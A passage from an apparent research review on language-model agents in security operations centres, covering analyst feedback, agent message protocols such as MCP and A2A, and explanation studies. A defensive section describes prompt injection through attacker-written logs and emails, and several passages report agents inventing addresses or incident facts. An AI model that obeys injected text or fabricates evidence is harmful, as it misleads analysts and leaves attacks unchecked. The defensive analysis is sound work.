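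Models also differ in how readily they ask questions. Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude, which is too late if the missing information is the goal. Newer models have replaced all three, so current agents may behave differently.

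Each question interrupts an analyst, so more questions are not always better. *LHAW* (2026), the benchmark from which Gulati and colleagues took their tasks, therefore measures the improvement per question as well as how often agents ask. *AM-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent can finish a task while breaking a constraint, or leave it unfinished because it rightly asked for clarification. A SOC that judged agents only by the number of alerts they closed would favour agents that guess instead of asking.

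### Corrections to past verdicts

Analysts already produce a verdict on every alert, so an agent can learn from those verdicts with little extra work from the analysts. In REFINE, the agent first triages a sample of past alerts. A language model then compares the agent's decisions with the analysts', looks for the cause of each mismatch and rewrites the agent's instructions. The system tests the new instructions on the sample and repeats the process.

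A verdict does not include the reason for it. Moosmann and colleagues asked their 12 analysts for both. Of the 72 verdicts, 60 (83%) were correct, but only 22 (31%) were correct and came with a valid explanation. In one case, harmless activity by software developers set off the alert. Eleven analysts gave the right verdict, but only one explained it properly. Some said the activity simply felt normal.

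The study covered a single SOC, and the time limit may have made the explanations worse, but it suggests that an agent can learn the wrong lesson from a correct verdict. If the system stores only the verdict, the agent has to infer the reason, but storing the analyst's explanation as well may give it a wrong one. It is safer for a correction to prompt someone to find the cause than for the agent to adopt it directly as a rule.

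### ContextBuddy: learning from what analysts look at

Analysts may find it easier to show which information they use than to explain why. *ContextBuddy* (2025) presents an assistant that learns from past investigations which information to consult for each type of alert. It was built and tested in three steps:

1. Simulated analysts, which were programs trained by reinforcement learning, examined events from two intrusion-detection datasets. They requested different types of context, such as packet counts or information about the content of the traffic, and then gave a verdict. The researchers recorded each request and decision.
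2. ContextBuddy used these records to learn which types of context went with which features of an alert. This is imitation learning, in which software copies the choices in a set of examples.
3. For a new alert, ContextBuddy suggested the context that seemed most relevant, and the user made the decision.

The suggestions improved simulated analysts' accuracy on both datasets. The researchers then tested the assistant on 13 people who were not security experts. Their accuracy rose from 65.4% without the assistant to 86.5% with it, and their time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. An iterative mode did not improve accuracy, so the benefit may depend on how the tool delivers its suggestions.

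This is good evidence that novices can benefit from being told where to look. Experienced analysts might gain less, because they already know. The study also does not show that software can learn the habits of human analysts, since the examples came from programs. Records of real analysts' work would allow a better test. *CORTEX* (Wei, 2025) describes a dataset of investigations from working SOCs that includes each analyst's actions and the tools' output.

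ContextBuddy also selects only from information that the system already has. It might learn that analysts check the change calendar when a tunnel alert comes in, but it could not learn about a contractor whose visit nobody recorded.

### The agent as an apprentice

Albanese and colleagues propose combining several of these channels. They compare the agent to an apprentice who picks up tacit knowledge, which people use but have never put into words. The agent carries out part of an investigation and gives its reasons. The analyst accepts the result, adds guidance or explains why it is wrong, and the software records the exchange.

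A researcher who works in the SOC also takes notes on what the analysts do and what they leave unsaid. The researcher reviews each exchange before the agent learns from it, removes factual errors and misleading reasoning, and labels the useful parts. The developers can then revise the agent's instructions, add to the documents it searches, or train the model further. Over time, the agent should need fewer corrections.

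Someone reviews an explanation before the agent learns from it, which addresses the problem that Moosmann and colleagues found. This review also takes skilled labour. Albanese and colleagues say that part-time or short-term fieldwork is enough, and they hope to automate some of the filtering later, but they have not yet shown that the benefits justify the work.

Their preliminary case study tested a much smaller part of the idea. An agent processed ten real tickets from a university SOC, and the researchers then investigated the same tickets by hand. The agent found relevant threat intelligence for eight. For the other two, it invented details such as addresses or domain names, looked them up and produced incorrect reports.

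The prototype did not learn from the analysts' corrections, so the study does not show whether the apprenticeship works. Four researchers worked on both this study and the university agent described earlier, which analysts taught mainly by editing its instructions.

Albanese and colleagues warn that an apprentice may also copy and reinforce an analyst's bias. An agent trained on the fifteen tunnel alerts that the university's analysts closed could learn to treat tunnels as harmless, even if nobody had confirmed who was using them.

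### When an instruction hides an attack

An analyst who is tired of these alerts might write "ignore tunnels". In terms of Bayes' rule, this sets the prior odds of an attack to zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The agent would close the alert however strong the evidence on FIN-07 became.

Chen, Long and Wang recorded a milder version of this mistake. They tested REFINE on a sample of 100 alerts about programs that access the part of Windows where login secrets are kept. Analysts had escalated 8 of them. With its first instructions, the agent escalated all 8, along with 44 harmless alerts. The revised instructions included an exception for programs that looked like trusted local software. Accuracy rose from 56% to 86%, but the agent now missed 2 of the 8 threats.

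REFINE rejected that revision because it missed known threats, though a manager who looked only at accuracy or workload would probably have kept it. The final version required stronger proof of a program's identity, escalated all 8 threats and was 91% accurate.

The instructions then went out of date. On 150 later alerts of the same type, average accuracy over three runs fell from 91% to 54%. About 88% of the harmless alerts came from programs that were not in the earlier sample, including new security tools and applications employees had started using. The agent still escalated every threat, so its errors meant extra work for analysts. The exception covered only programs with proof of identity, so unfamiliar ones usually went to a person. An instruction like "Ignore tunnels" would be more dangerous when out of date, because it would also cover tunnels that nobody had seen before.

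Results were worse for alerts about suspicious programs running on a computer. On later alerts, REFINE missed about 19% of the threats, compared with 23% for an agent with no learned instructions. Two other learning methods, ACE and GEPA, missed 42% and 51%, so learning from past verdicts can be worse than not learning at all. The study counted an alert as a threat only if the company's analysts had escalated it, so the real rates could be higher if the analysts missed some attacks too.

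### Scope, author, reason and expiry date

A safer exception states where it applies, who wrote it, why, and when it ends. Suppose the contractor confirms using ngrok and the company approves it. The analyst could replace "ignore tunnels" with this:

- **Scope:** ngrok on FIN-07 between 18:00 and 22:30, if the contractor confirms the session by phone. The exception does not apply if there are signs of malware.
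- **Author:** the evening analyst, with the finance manager's approval.
- **Reason:** the contractor is replacing the payroll software.
- **Expiry date:** noon on Friday.

Some evidence supports defining the scope of each exception. REFINE requires each exception to state when it applies, when it does not and what happens if it conflicts with evidence of risk. Narrowing the exception for trusted software restored detection of the missed threats, although the researchers did not test the effect of writing down the scope by itself.

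Better evidence supports testing instructions against known threats before use. REFINE accepts a new version only if it escalates every threat in the sample. If no version passes, people continue to triage the alerts. When the researchers removed both this check and the repeated rounds of revision, only one run in three produced instructions that caught every known threat. Instructions that pass the test can still miss later threats, as the 19% miss rate shows.

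Chen, Long and Wang therefore also propose that analysts review a sample of the alerts the agent has closed. A single missed threat would trigger a new round of learning. Their experiments used stored alerts, so they do not show how quickly such reviews would catch a bad instruction in daily work.

Neither they nor Banstola and colleagues, whose agent kept named versions of its instructions, measured the effect of recording an author, a reason or an expiry date. There are still sensible arguments for all three. An author's name lets colleagues check whether that person was allowed to make the exception. The name offers less protection against an intruder who has taken over an analyst's account, and REFINE's design assumes that nobody tampers with the verdicts it learns from. A written reason helps the next shift decide whether the exception still makes sense, but a second person should check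 the reason because analysts often explained correct verdicts wrongly.

An expiry date limits the harm from an exception that everyone has forgotten. It works best for planned changes, which usually have a known end. For facts that change more slowly, such as a computer's purpose, a review date is more practical, because an automatic expiry would bring back false alarms while the fact was still true. Software can enforce either date only if the date is stored in its own machine-readable field.

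## Which message formats carry threat context, findings and orders?

Six published formats cover parts of what an analyst and a security agent need to exchange. OASIS, an international standards body, publishes four of them, STIX, TAXII, OpenC2 and CACAO, for security products in general. The other two are for language-model agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects them to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects them to one another. A SOC could send every message about FIN-07 with some combination of the six, but it would have to send several important items as plain text or in fields it invented.

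| Format | Purpose | Version | How it involves a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIX | Describing threats | 2.1, June 2021, with draft corrections from April 2025 | No mechanism for questions |
| TAXII | Moving threat intelligence between organisations | 2.1, June 2021 | No mechanism for questions |
| OpenC2 | Sending commands to security tools | 1.0, November 2019; second draft of 2.0, May 2024 | No mechanism for questions |
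| CACAO | Writing and sharing response playbooks | 2.0, November 2023 | A manual step in the playbook |
| MCP | Connecting a language model to tools and data | 28 July 2026 | A form or a link to a web page |
| A2A | Passing tasks between agents | 1.0.0 | A task state called "input required" |

### STIX and TAXII: threat intelligence

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) describes threats as linked objects, such as an attack group, a piece of malware or an indicator (a pattern that suggests an attack). TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) sends these descriptions between organisations over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that websites use. Both began as specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security, and OASIS (2021) approved the current versions together. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) contains draft corrections to STIX 2.1.

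In the case of FIN-07, STIX is a good format for the news that criminals have broken into two similar firms. If those firms published the internet addresses the criminals used, the SOC could receive them as STIX indicators and search its own logs for them. A sample indicator in EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties*, the documentation for a threat-intelligence product, consists of a pattern that matches one address, the label "malicious-activity" and the date from which the indicator is valid. An indicator can also have an end date, which is useful because addresses are often reassigned to other users.

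STIX is poorly suited to recording the contractor's visit. Its object types describe attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, but none describes authorised maintenance. An analyst could describe the visit in a free-text note object, but nothing would prompt another product to check that note when triaging an alert.

STIX objects can also carry a confidence value, a whole number from 0 to 100. Kelley, an analyst at the Center for Internet Security, defined it in the 2017 proposal for the field as the producer's confidence that the data are correct. Teams that use words or another scale can convert their ratings to this number with fixed mappings. These exist for low/medium/high, a scale from 0 to 10, standard phrases of probability and the Admiralty Code, in which a letter grades the reliability of a source and a number grades the credibility of its report.

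dogesec, a company that produces intelligence in STIX, lists the mapping for the Admiralty numbers. "Confirmed by other sources" becomes 90, "probably true" 70, "possibly true" 50, "doubtful" 30 and "improbable" 10. "Truth cannot be judged" becomes no value at all, so a reader cannot distinguish an analyst who considered the question and found it unanswerable from one who left the field blank.

The mapping also drops the letter, which rates the source's reliability. A trusted colleague's remark about the contractor and an anonymous forum post would both score 50 if each was rated "possibly true". According to dogesec, STIX has no simple, standard way to represent the whole code. EclecticIQ's product has a separate field for source reliability in its own format, but that field is empty after the import in the documentation's example. Testing is needed to establish how far anyone should rely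 on such a number when a language model produces it.

### OpenC2 and CACAO: commands and procedures

OpenC2 (Open Command and Control) is a language for sending commands to security tools. A producer, usually a management program, sends a command to a consumer, the device or software that carries it out. The consumer can reply with its status. Each command combines an action, such as "contain", with a target, such as the device FIN-07. OASIS's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) TC* lists profiles that adapt the language to particular products, including one for endpoint detection and response tools, which can isolate a computer.

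OASIS's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0* (2019) describes the language as necessary but insufficient for a coordinated response, and places sensing, analysis and the choice of action outside its scope. The reasons for isolating FIN-07, and the doubt about who opened the tunnel, therefore belong in a separate message. The software that sends the command also has to confirm that the analyst agreed before sending it. OASIS's *OpenC2 Language Specification v2.0* (2024) is the second committee draft of a successor.

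CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) is a format for the playbooks that a SOAR runs. OASIS's *Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations (CACAO) for Cyber Security TC* says organisations can use it to write machine-readable playbooks, sign them digitally and share them with each other. The signature lets a recipient check that nobody has altered the playbook since its author signed it. Playbooks can also have start and end dates. According to OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks v2.0* (2023), the current version is a committee specification, a stage below a full OASIS standard.

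A playbook can include steps for people. The security company S4E's own playbooks have a separate "approval" step, which S4E converts into a CACAO manual action with a human target. Asking the finance manager to approve an isolation and asking a technician to unplug a cable are then both manual actions, so the playbook's author has to state in the approval step that a refusal stops the isolation.

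CACAO would suit a standing procedure for payroll computers: call the owner, obtain approval, isolate the computer, then check the tunnel. It is less suited to the investigation itself, but an agent could start a signed CACAO playbook when it reaches steps whose order should not vary.

### How MCP and A2A put a question to a person

MCP connects a client, which is an application that contains a language model, to servers that offer tools, such as a log search or a program that isolates computers. The model chooses a tool, the client sends the call, and the server returns text, structured data or both. MCP is already widely used. The July release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads across the main software kits.

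Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that a person "should" always be able to deny a tool call. In Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifications, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a product can conform to MCP without letting an analyst deny tool calls.

A tool can also ask for information partway through a call, which MCP calls elicitation. On FIN-07 it would work like this:

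1. The agent calls the isolation tool and names FIN-07.
2. The tool's server returns the result type "input_required", with a message for the analyst and a description of the fields to fill in.
3. The client displays a form and shows which server is asking.
4. The analyst accepts, declines or cancels.
5. The client repeats the original call with the analyst's answer attached.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) limits these forms to simple fields for text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list. It distinguishes declining, an explicit refusal, from cancelling, which includes closing the window or the page failing to load. Neither response permits the isolation. The agent should look for another course after a refusal, but it may need to ask again after a cancellation because the analyst may never have seen the question.

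For passwords and other secrets, the server must send the analyst to a web page instead of a form. "Accept" then means only that the analyst agreed to open the page. The client repeats the original call to learn whether the analyst finished there.

Elicitation in MCP covers questions that come from a tool. When the agent itself needs to know whether the payroll server sends its logs to the SIEM, it asks in the ordinary conversation with the analyst, and MCP does not prescribe a format for the question.

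A2A is for agents, perhaps built by different companies, that hand work to one another. The SOC's agent might ask a second agent, supplied with the endpoint tool, to examine FIN-07. The second agent publishes an agent card describing its abilities and how to reach it. It reports a task's progress as a series of states and delivers its results as artifacts, which can contain text, files or structured data. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still list protocol version 1.0.0 for the company's 2 November release.

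Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines the task states, which include "working", "completed", "failed", "rejected" and "input required". The "input required" state pauses the task until somebody supplies more information. The client software determines how the agent's question reaches a person. AG2's *Advanced*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, describes a client that passes the question to a function that can ask a person, then continues with the reply. The question does not appear in the final response, so a SOC that wants a record of who answered what has to keep one separately.

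The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. This makes it easier to connect products from competing companies, but analysts cannot see the second agent's searches and failed lookups unless its developers include them in the results. Each A2A message also has a role, either "user" or "agent", and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines "user" as the client that sends the request. That client may be another agent, so the label "user" does not show that a person gave an order.

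### FIN-07 as five messages

Suppose the analyst phones the contractor, who denies using ngrok, and the agent then proposes to isolate the computer. The exchange below uses A2A for context and findings, MCP for the approval, and OpenC2 for the command. A "standard field" here means one whose meaning the specification defines.

| Message | Items with a standard field | Items with no standard field |
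|---|---|---|
| Analyst's context, 21:50 (A2A message) | Message number; related task; text: "A contractor is working on FIN-07 this week" | Source: shift handover, unconfirmed. Valid until: noon on Friday |
| Agent's finding, 21:55 (A2A artifact) | Name and description; the log entry for ngrok, as structured data | Verdict: uncertain. Confidence. Not checked: the payroll server's logs. Depends on this assumption: the clerk left at five |
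| Proposed isolation, 22:05 (MCP form) | Message explaining the request; a yes-or-no question | Depends on this assumption: the contractor told the truth. Expected effect on the payroll. Valid until: 22:20 |
| Analyst's reply, 22:08 (MCP response) | "Accept"; the answer "yes" | Agreed with: the finance manager. Valid until: 22:20 |
| Command and confirmation, 22:09 to 22:10 (OpenC2) | Action "contain"; target FIN-07; status "processing", then "OK" | Tunnel closed: seen in the firewall's log. Not checked: the payroll server. Threat contained: not established |

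Most of the items in the right-hand column affect how much the analyst can rely on the message. STIX indicators and CACAO playbooks already have an end date, but the A2A message about the contractor does not.

The easiest item to lose is the fact that something was not checked. In MCP, a malformed request produces a protocol error, and a tool that fails returns a result marked as an error. A search for activity on the payroll server, which sends no logs to the SIEM, would produce neither error, so someone has to build a warning into the tool, such as by having it report when each machine last sent a log.

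Developers can add the missing fields themselves. A2A messages have a free-form metadata area and allow extensions, developers of Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools can define their input and output fields, and STIX has an extension mechanism. This works well inside one SOC that controls the software at both ends, but less well between products. MCP's maintainers pointed out in a March 2026 blog post on tool labels that off-the-shelf clients will not read a field they don't recognize, so one product could ignore a "valid until" field that another product added.

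### When free text is better than a field

Free text has advantages even where a field exists. The analyst's knowledge of FIN-07 is something like "a contractor is probably working late, but I don't know whether anyone approved ngrok", which fits easily into a sentence. A yes-or-no field for "Is this activity authorised?" would force the analyst to guess, and the agent would receive the guess as a fact. Free text is also quicker to write and leaves room for information that the form's designer did not expect, which may be what matters most on an unusual alert.

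Fields are better for anything that software has to enforce. "Leave it isolated until Friday" could mean until midnight on Thursday or until the end of Friday, and the payroll is due at noon on Friday. A date and time field removes the ambiguity, and the software can refuse an approval that leaves it blank. A language model might interpret the sentence correctly nearly every time, but an analyst should not have to depend on that for an action on a payroll computer. Fields also make records usable later. For example, dogesec wants source ratings in a form that teams can search, sort and filter.

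A sensible division is to put the target, action, time limits, sender and current state in fields, and the reasons and doubts in text. The two should not repeat each other, because copies can differ. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that a tool which returns structured data also return the same data as text, for compatibility with older clients. Its August 2026 roadmap says that a developer cannot tell which version a client will give to the model. If the text reads "FIN-07 isolated" while the structured field still reads "pending", the analyst and the agent may act on different information. Generating the duplicate text from the fields avoids this.

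### Received, executed, contained

After the analyst approves the isolation, three things have to happen in order, and each needs its own evidence: the tool receives the command, it cuts FIN-07 off from the network, and the attacker loses the ability to continue.

- **Command received:** the tool has accepted the order. FIN-07 may be switched off or out of reach, so the tunnel could still be open.
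- **Command executed:** the tool reports that it has isolated FIN-07. This concerns one computer and relies on the tool's own account.
- **Threat contained:** the SOC has checked that the attack cannot continue elsewhere. The firewall's log shows the tunnel closed, no other computer is using the service, the clerk has a new password and nobody has reached the payroll server.

OpenC2 lets a producer request a reply when a command is received or completed. Docs.rs' *openc2 0.2.0*, the documentation of a software library, lists status codes including 102 for "processing", 200 for "OK", 403 for "forbidden" and 503 for "service unavailable". There is no code for a contained threat, because that is a judgement about the attacker, and the tool that isolates FIN-07 has no view of the rest of the network. "Contain" is also the name of the action, so a tired analyst could easily read "contain: OK"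 on a dashboard as meaning that the attack is contained, when it refers only to the command.

If the analyst mistakes "received" for "executed", they may stop watching a tunnel through which data is still leaving. Mistaking "executed" for "contained" is probably worse, because the analyst then closes the alert, and an intruder who moved to the payroll server before 22:09 can carry on there unwatched. The payroll server's logs are missing, so nobody can confirm containment overnight. The accurate status is "FIN-07 isolated, containment not established", and the analyst should leave the case open until someone has examined the server directly.

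The words that MCP and A2A use for finished work can be mistaken for confirmation that a security action succeeded. In MCP, the result type "complete" means that the server needs no further input. A failed call can also return it, with the error marked separately, so a client that reads only the result type would report a failed isolation as complete. In A2A, "completed" means that the task finished successfully, but the task may only have been to send the command.

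A missing reply is also hard to interpret, because the tool may already have acted. According to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026), a broken connection now loses the pending request, and the client must send it again as a new one. TinyFish's newsletter article *The protocol learned to stop and ask* cites May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP does not itself enforce idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. The same concern applies when a client repeats a call to deliver the analyst's answer.

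Repeating an isolation order immediately does no harm, but a delayed retry can reverse a later decision. For example, the SOC might release FIN-07 on Friday morning so that the clerk can send the payroll, only for the retry to isolate it again. To prevent this, the order needs a number that the tool records and an expiry time after which the tool rejects the order. The agent should also check the computer's current state before resending an order.

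An A2A client can request that an order be cancelled, but the specification does not guarantee success, because the task may have already finished. An analyst who presses "cancel" at 22:09 needs to know whether FIN-07 is still connected, which the request alone cannot confirm.

### Why text from logs and emails must stay data

A security agent reads a great deal of text that strangers wrote, including emails, web addresses, file names and user input recorded in logs. In a real attack, some of that text comes from the attacker. Traditional software can keep such text separate from its own program, but a language model receives the analyst's instructions and the contents of an email as one body of text. The maintainers accept in their March post that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has placed in a document.

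The agent should therefore treat this text only as evidence. It may quote a log entry, search for similar ones or ask the analyst about it, but nothing in the entry can change the agent's task or permissions. If an email on FIN-07 states that the IT department has approved ngrok, the agent has learned only that someone wrote this, and the IT department would have to confirm the approval.

Telling the model to follow this rule helps but doesn't guarantee that it will, so the surrounding software has to enforce the rule too. The March post discusses a warning by the programmer Simon Willison about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A SOC agent can hardly avoid the first two, because its job is to examine suspicious material in private records. The SOC has more control over what the agent can send or change. It can limit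 the agent's network connections, give it read-only tools, as the university did, and require the isolation tool to check for an analyst's approval sent by a separate route.

Tools in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can carry labels that help with this, such as whether a tool only reads or can also destroy something, and whether it deals with outside sources. A client could use them to require approval for every action after the agent has read untrusted text. The labels are hints, and a malicious server can supply false ones, so the maintainers advise developers who need a guarantee to rely on network controls and sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment. Labels for how trustworthy content is were still proposals in March, and the MCP group that works on labels still lists whether tool call results should carry them at all as an open question.

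Structured fields alone do not remove the danger. A field called "file name" has a clear meaning, but whoever named the file chose the text that appears in that field.

Provenance, the record of where information came from, helps the software to apply the rule. If each item is labelled "typed by the analyst", "from the asset database" or "from an incoming email", the client can let only what the analyst typed alter the task. Agents have to keep this label when they pass information on. If one agent summarises an email and sends the summary to a second agent through A2A without attaching the source, the second agent receives a message from a known partner, with nothing to show that the content came from a stranger.

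Authentication confirms who sent a message but does not establish the provenance of its content, so the SIEM can be the authentic sender of a log entry whose wording an attacker chose. Authentication matters most for orders, where the isolation tool must verify that the approval came from the evening analyst. A2A allows a digital signature on an agent card, which protects the agent's description but does not by itself authenticate anything the agent sends later. MCP's authorisation still assumes that a person approves access in a browser. The August roadmap's goals include a standard way to recognise agents that act for someone who is absent, so for now a SOC has to define for itself which agents, if any, may pass on an analyst's order.

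## What should an agent show so that an analyst can check its findings?

An analyst can check a finding quickly if the agent shows the record behind it. Without the record, the analyst has to repeat the search or accept the finding unchecked. Studies of older security tools, model-written incident summaries and military robots indirectly support showing records. None of these studies compared an ordinary written report with a list of claims that each point to a record.

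### Four kinds of explanation

People use the word "explanation" for four different things, which allow different checks.

| What the analyst sees | Example on FIN-07 | What the analyst can verify | Is it a faithful account of how the verdict arose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that drove a classifier | "New program" and "late hour" raised the score most | Whether the classifier relies on sensible clues | Roughly, for the classifier's score |
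| The agent's written reasons | "Suspicious, because no work was planned" | Whether the argument makes sense | Not necessarily |
| The trace of tool calls | A search of 30 days of firewall logs, with its result | What the agent looked for and what came back | Yes for its actions, no for how it weighed the results |
| The source evidence | The log entry for the start of ngrok | Whether a particular fact is true | It does not describe the reasoning at all |

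A classifier is a program that sorts items into groups, such as malicious and harmless files, by their measurable features. Methods such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each feature contributed to the result. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a log entry for a failed login by a nonexistent user called "admin". SHAP would assign high scores to the words "invalid user" and "admin" and to the address the attempt came from. SHAP and LIME change the input and observe how the output changes, so the scores only approximate the classifier's behaviour. The scores also don't show whether the login was an attack, since an administrator who forgot the right username could produce the same entry.

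A language model's written reasons are not guaranteed to match what produced its verdict. An agent might judge FIN-07 to be under attack mainly because the alert's title sounds alarming, then cite the empty change calendar. The reasons are still worth reading because the analyst can reject a bad argument, such as one that relies on the unused calendar. Likewise, the human analysts Moosmann and colleagues tested often gave wrong explanations for correct verdicts, and neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain well.

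The trace is more dependable as a record of actions, if the surrounding software writes it and the model cannot edit it. An analyst can see from it that the agent never searched for activity on the payroll server, but not which search results determined the verdict.

An analyst can best check a fact about the network against the source evidence. But the agent chooses which records to display, and it may omit one that contradicts its verdict even if every record it shows is genuine. The analyst therefore also needs the trace to check what the agent overlooked.

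### What analysts wanted from earlier tools

Long before they had language-model agents, analysts complained about alarms they could not check. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Most worked with tools that compare network traffic with signatures, patterns taken from known attacks. Only two of the 20 surveyed used tools based on machine learning.

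Some commercial tools gave a one-sentence description of an alarm and kept the rule behind it secret. An incident responder said it was hard to respect an alarm that came without a reason. A lead analyst felt "pretty blind" without the raw traffic, because the part that matched the signature and the few bytes after it were not enough to confirm an attack. The same analyst complained that a SIEM sometimes gave too much information.

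An example from the interviews shows why analysts need to see the raw traffic. "Drop table" is a database command that deletes a table, so a signature for database attacks matches those words. One customer of a monitoring company sold a product called a drop table, apparently a piece of furniture, and every sale raised an alarm. Even a clear explanation of the rule would have made the alarm sound plausible, but the order itself would have shown that it was an ordinary sale. The 99% in the paper's title comes from another lead analyst's estimate of false positives. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of these to benign triggers.

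They recommend that alarms be reliable, explainable and contextual, that they support analysts' own questions, and that tools adapt to each organisation. These aims are sensible, but the interviews could not show which would improve verdicts.

In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues asked 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022 about four kinds of explanation from machine-learning tools: the most important features, a confidence score, similar past cases, and the history of the file or address in question. For each kind, 14 to 16 of the practitioners thought it would help.

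Ten of the practitioners wanted to check whether the model was working correctly, and nine wanted to understand the attack. Six would have used a confidence score to judge the model, but nobody mentioned it as a way to understand an attack. Similar cases could help with both, though one developer had found that examples from around the world confused people and examples from their own network were more practical.

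Some also worried that explanations would add to their work, or that a wrong one would lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Rules were not always easier to understand than machine learning, particularly for an analyst who had not written them.

Analysts may not use an explanation in their work even if they approve of it in an interview. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues added explanations to a malware classifier that a team of 11 analysts already used. For each suspicious file, a bar chart ranked the features that had pushed the result towards "malicious" or "benign". The analysts made little use of the charts, and their decisions did not become more accurate.

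The location of the charts probably contributed. The classifier's result appeared in the system where analysts handled incidents, but the charts explaining it were in a separate scanning tool. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* lists weak integration with other tools, formats that do not match security concepts, and delays during live investigations among the most persistent barriers to such explanations. The screenshots that persuaded the university's analysts were already a normal part of a report, so they avoided the integration and format problems.

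Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept less accurate output when its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This is a reason to show evidence, but something that only looks like evidence might make a wrong verdict more convincing.

### Incident summaries at Google

The largest risk with written reasons is that they are wrong. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model made mistakes when writing up investigations that people had already finished. They chose 50 closed incidents at Google from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusion, cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received everything in each ticket except the final summary and wrote its own. This was easier than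 a SOC agent's job because the model did not have to find anything.

Eighteen of Google's security analysts took part in the study, and 12 had more than ten years' experience. In the first experiment, 15 of the 18 read tickets and compared the original human summary with the model's, without being told which was which. They made 211 comparisons and preferred the human summary in 128 (61%). They criticised the model's summary for missing details in 73 comparisons (35%) and for factual errors in 89 (42%). Several analysts judged each incident, so these percentages are shares of comparisons rather than of summaries.

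The model did worst on malware, where analysts preferred the human summary in 33 of 42 comparisons and found important details missing in 26. They were evenly split on phishing and cryptocurrency mining. Analysts pointed out factual errors in only 9 of the 211 comparisons. In 87, they praised the model's summary for its relevant details, many of which the human author had left out.

Many of the model's errors would be hard to notice without the ticket:

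- It gave the impression that malware had been blocked before it ran, when the first stage had run and only the second was stopped.
- It gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware.
- It attributed a recommendation to a support engineer that had come from the security analyst.
- It stated that a project's owner was working to improve security, which appeared nowhere in the ticket.

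The instructions may explain some of the omissions. The model was told to write two or three sentences that a junior colleague could follow, without technical words, code or dates. It was also told to say what "is being done" about the incident, which might have encouraged it to invent an answer when the ticket had none.

In the second experiment, 15 analysts wrote summaries, some from a blank page and some from the model's draft. They edited 75 drafts and changed a median of 27% of the text. They reported correcting facts at least a little in 44 of the 75 (59%). Editing was easier than starting from scratch for 36 drafts and harder for 13. The average time, including reading the ticket, was 250 seconds with a draft and 310 without, but the difference could be due to chance.

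Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%), preferred the original in 17, and rated the two about equal in the other 17. This suggests that people and the model wrote well together, though the comparison favoured the edited drafts. Analysts wrote the originals during their daily work, perhaps in a hurry, but edited the drafts in an experiment where they were told what a good summary contains. A fairer test would have compared the edited drafts with the summaries that analysts wrote from scratch in the same experiment. Kramer and colleagues also do not report how many factual errors remained after editing.

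The participants were less enthusiastic. Of the 13 who answered a survey, 7 preferred to start from a draft and 5 preferred to write alone. The main complaint was the effort of checking facts. One analyst valued writing the summary as a chance to confirm that the investigation had followed every lead, and starting from a draft removes that chance.

Much stronger models have replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a current model would probably make fewer errors on these tickets. An analyst would still have to check every draft, including those without errors. Kramer and colleagues suggest having the model check its own summary and link every finding to a statement that an analyst recorded in the ticket. They did not test this, but the links would at least show the analyst where to look.

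### Experiments on the SAT model

Experiments in military robotics tested whether people make better decisions when an agent discloses more. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five of them for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Three used the SAT model, whose levels cover an agent's actions, its reasons and the outcomes it projects. The other two, one about a convoy and one about a route for soldiers, added information in a similar way.

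| Task | What the display added, step by step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two plans for unmanned vehicles | Plan; reasons; uncertainty | Reasons raised correct acceptance of the agent's plan by 11 points to 87%, and uncertainty took it to 89%. Correct rejection rose by 12 points to 67%, then to 81% |
| Choose between two plans, with projections | Plan and reasons; projected success; uncertainty | Correct acceptance was highest with everything shown, but usability was lowest. The researchers did not report whether these differences were significant |
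| Follow a robot that accompanies an infantry squad | Status; reasons; predicted outcomes; uncertainty | Comprehension and projection were best with predicted outcomes and did not improve further with uncertainty |
| Reroute a convoy | Recommendation; reason; age of the report behind it | Wrong acceptances were fewest with the reason alone. Adding the report's age removed the benefit |
| Guide soldiers along a route | Colour-coded routes; reasons; predicted use of resources | In one of two experiments, reasons cut fuel use, and predictions reversed part of the saving |

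Giving reasons was the most consistently useful addition. It helped people accept good recommendations and, more importantly for a SOC, reject bad ones. The results for other additions conflict. For example, showing uncertainty helped people reject bad plans for unmanned vehicles but did not improve their understanding of the squad's robot.

None of the three experiments that measured workload found that extra information changed it. Of the three that measured response time, only the soldiers' route experiment found an increase, in one of its two parts.

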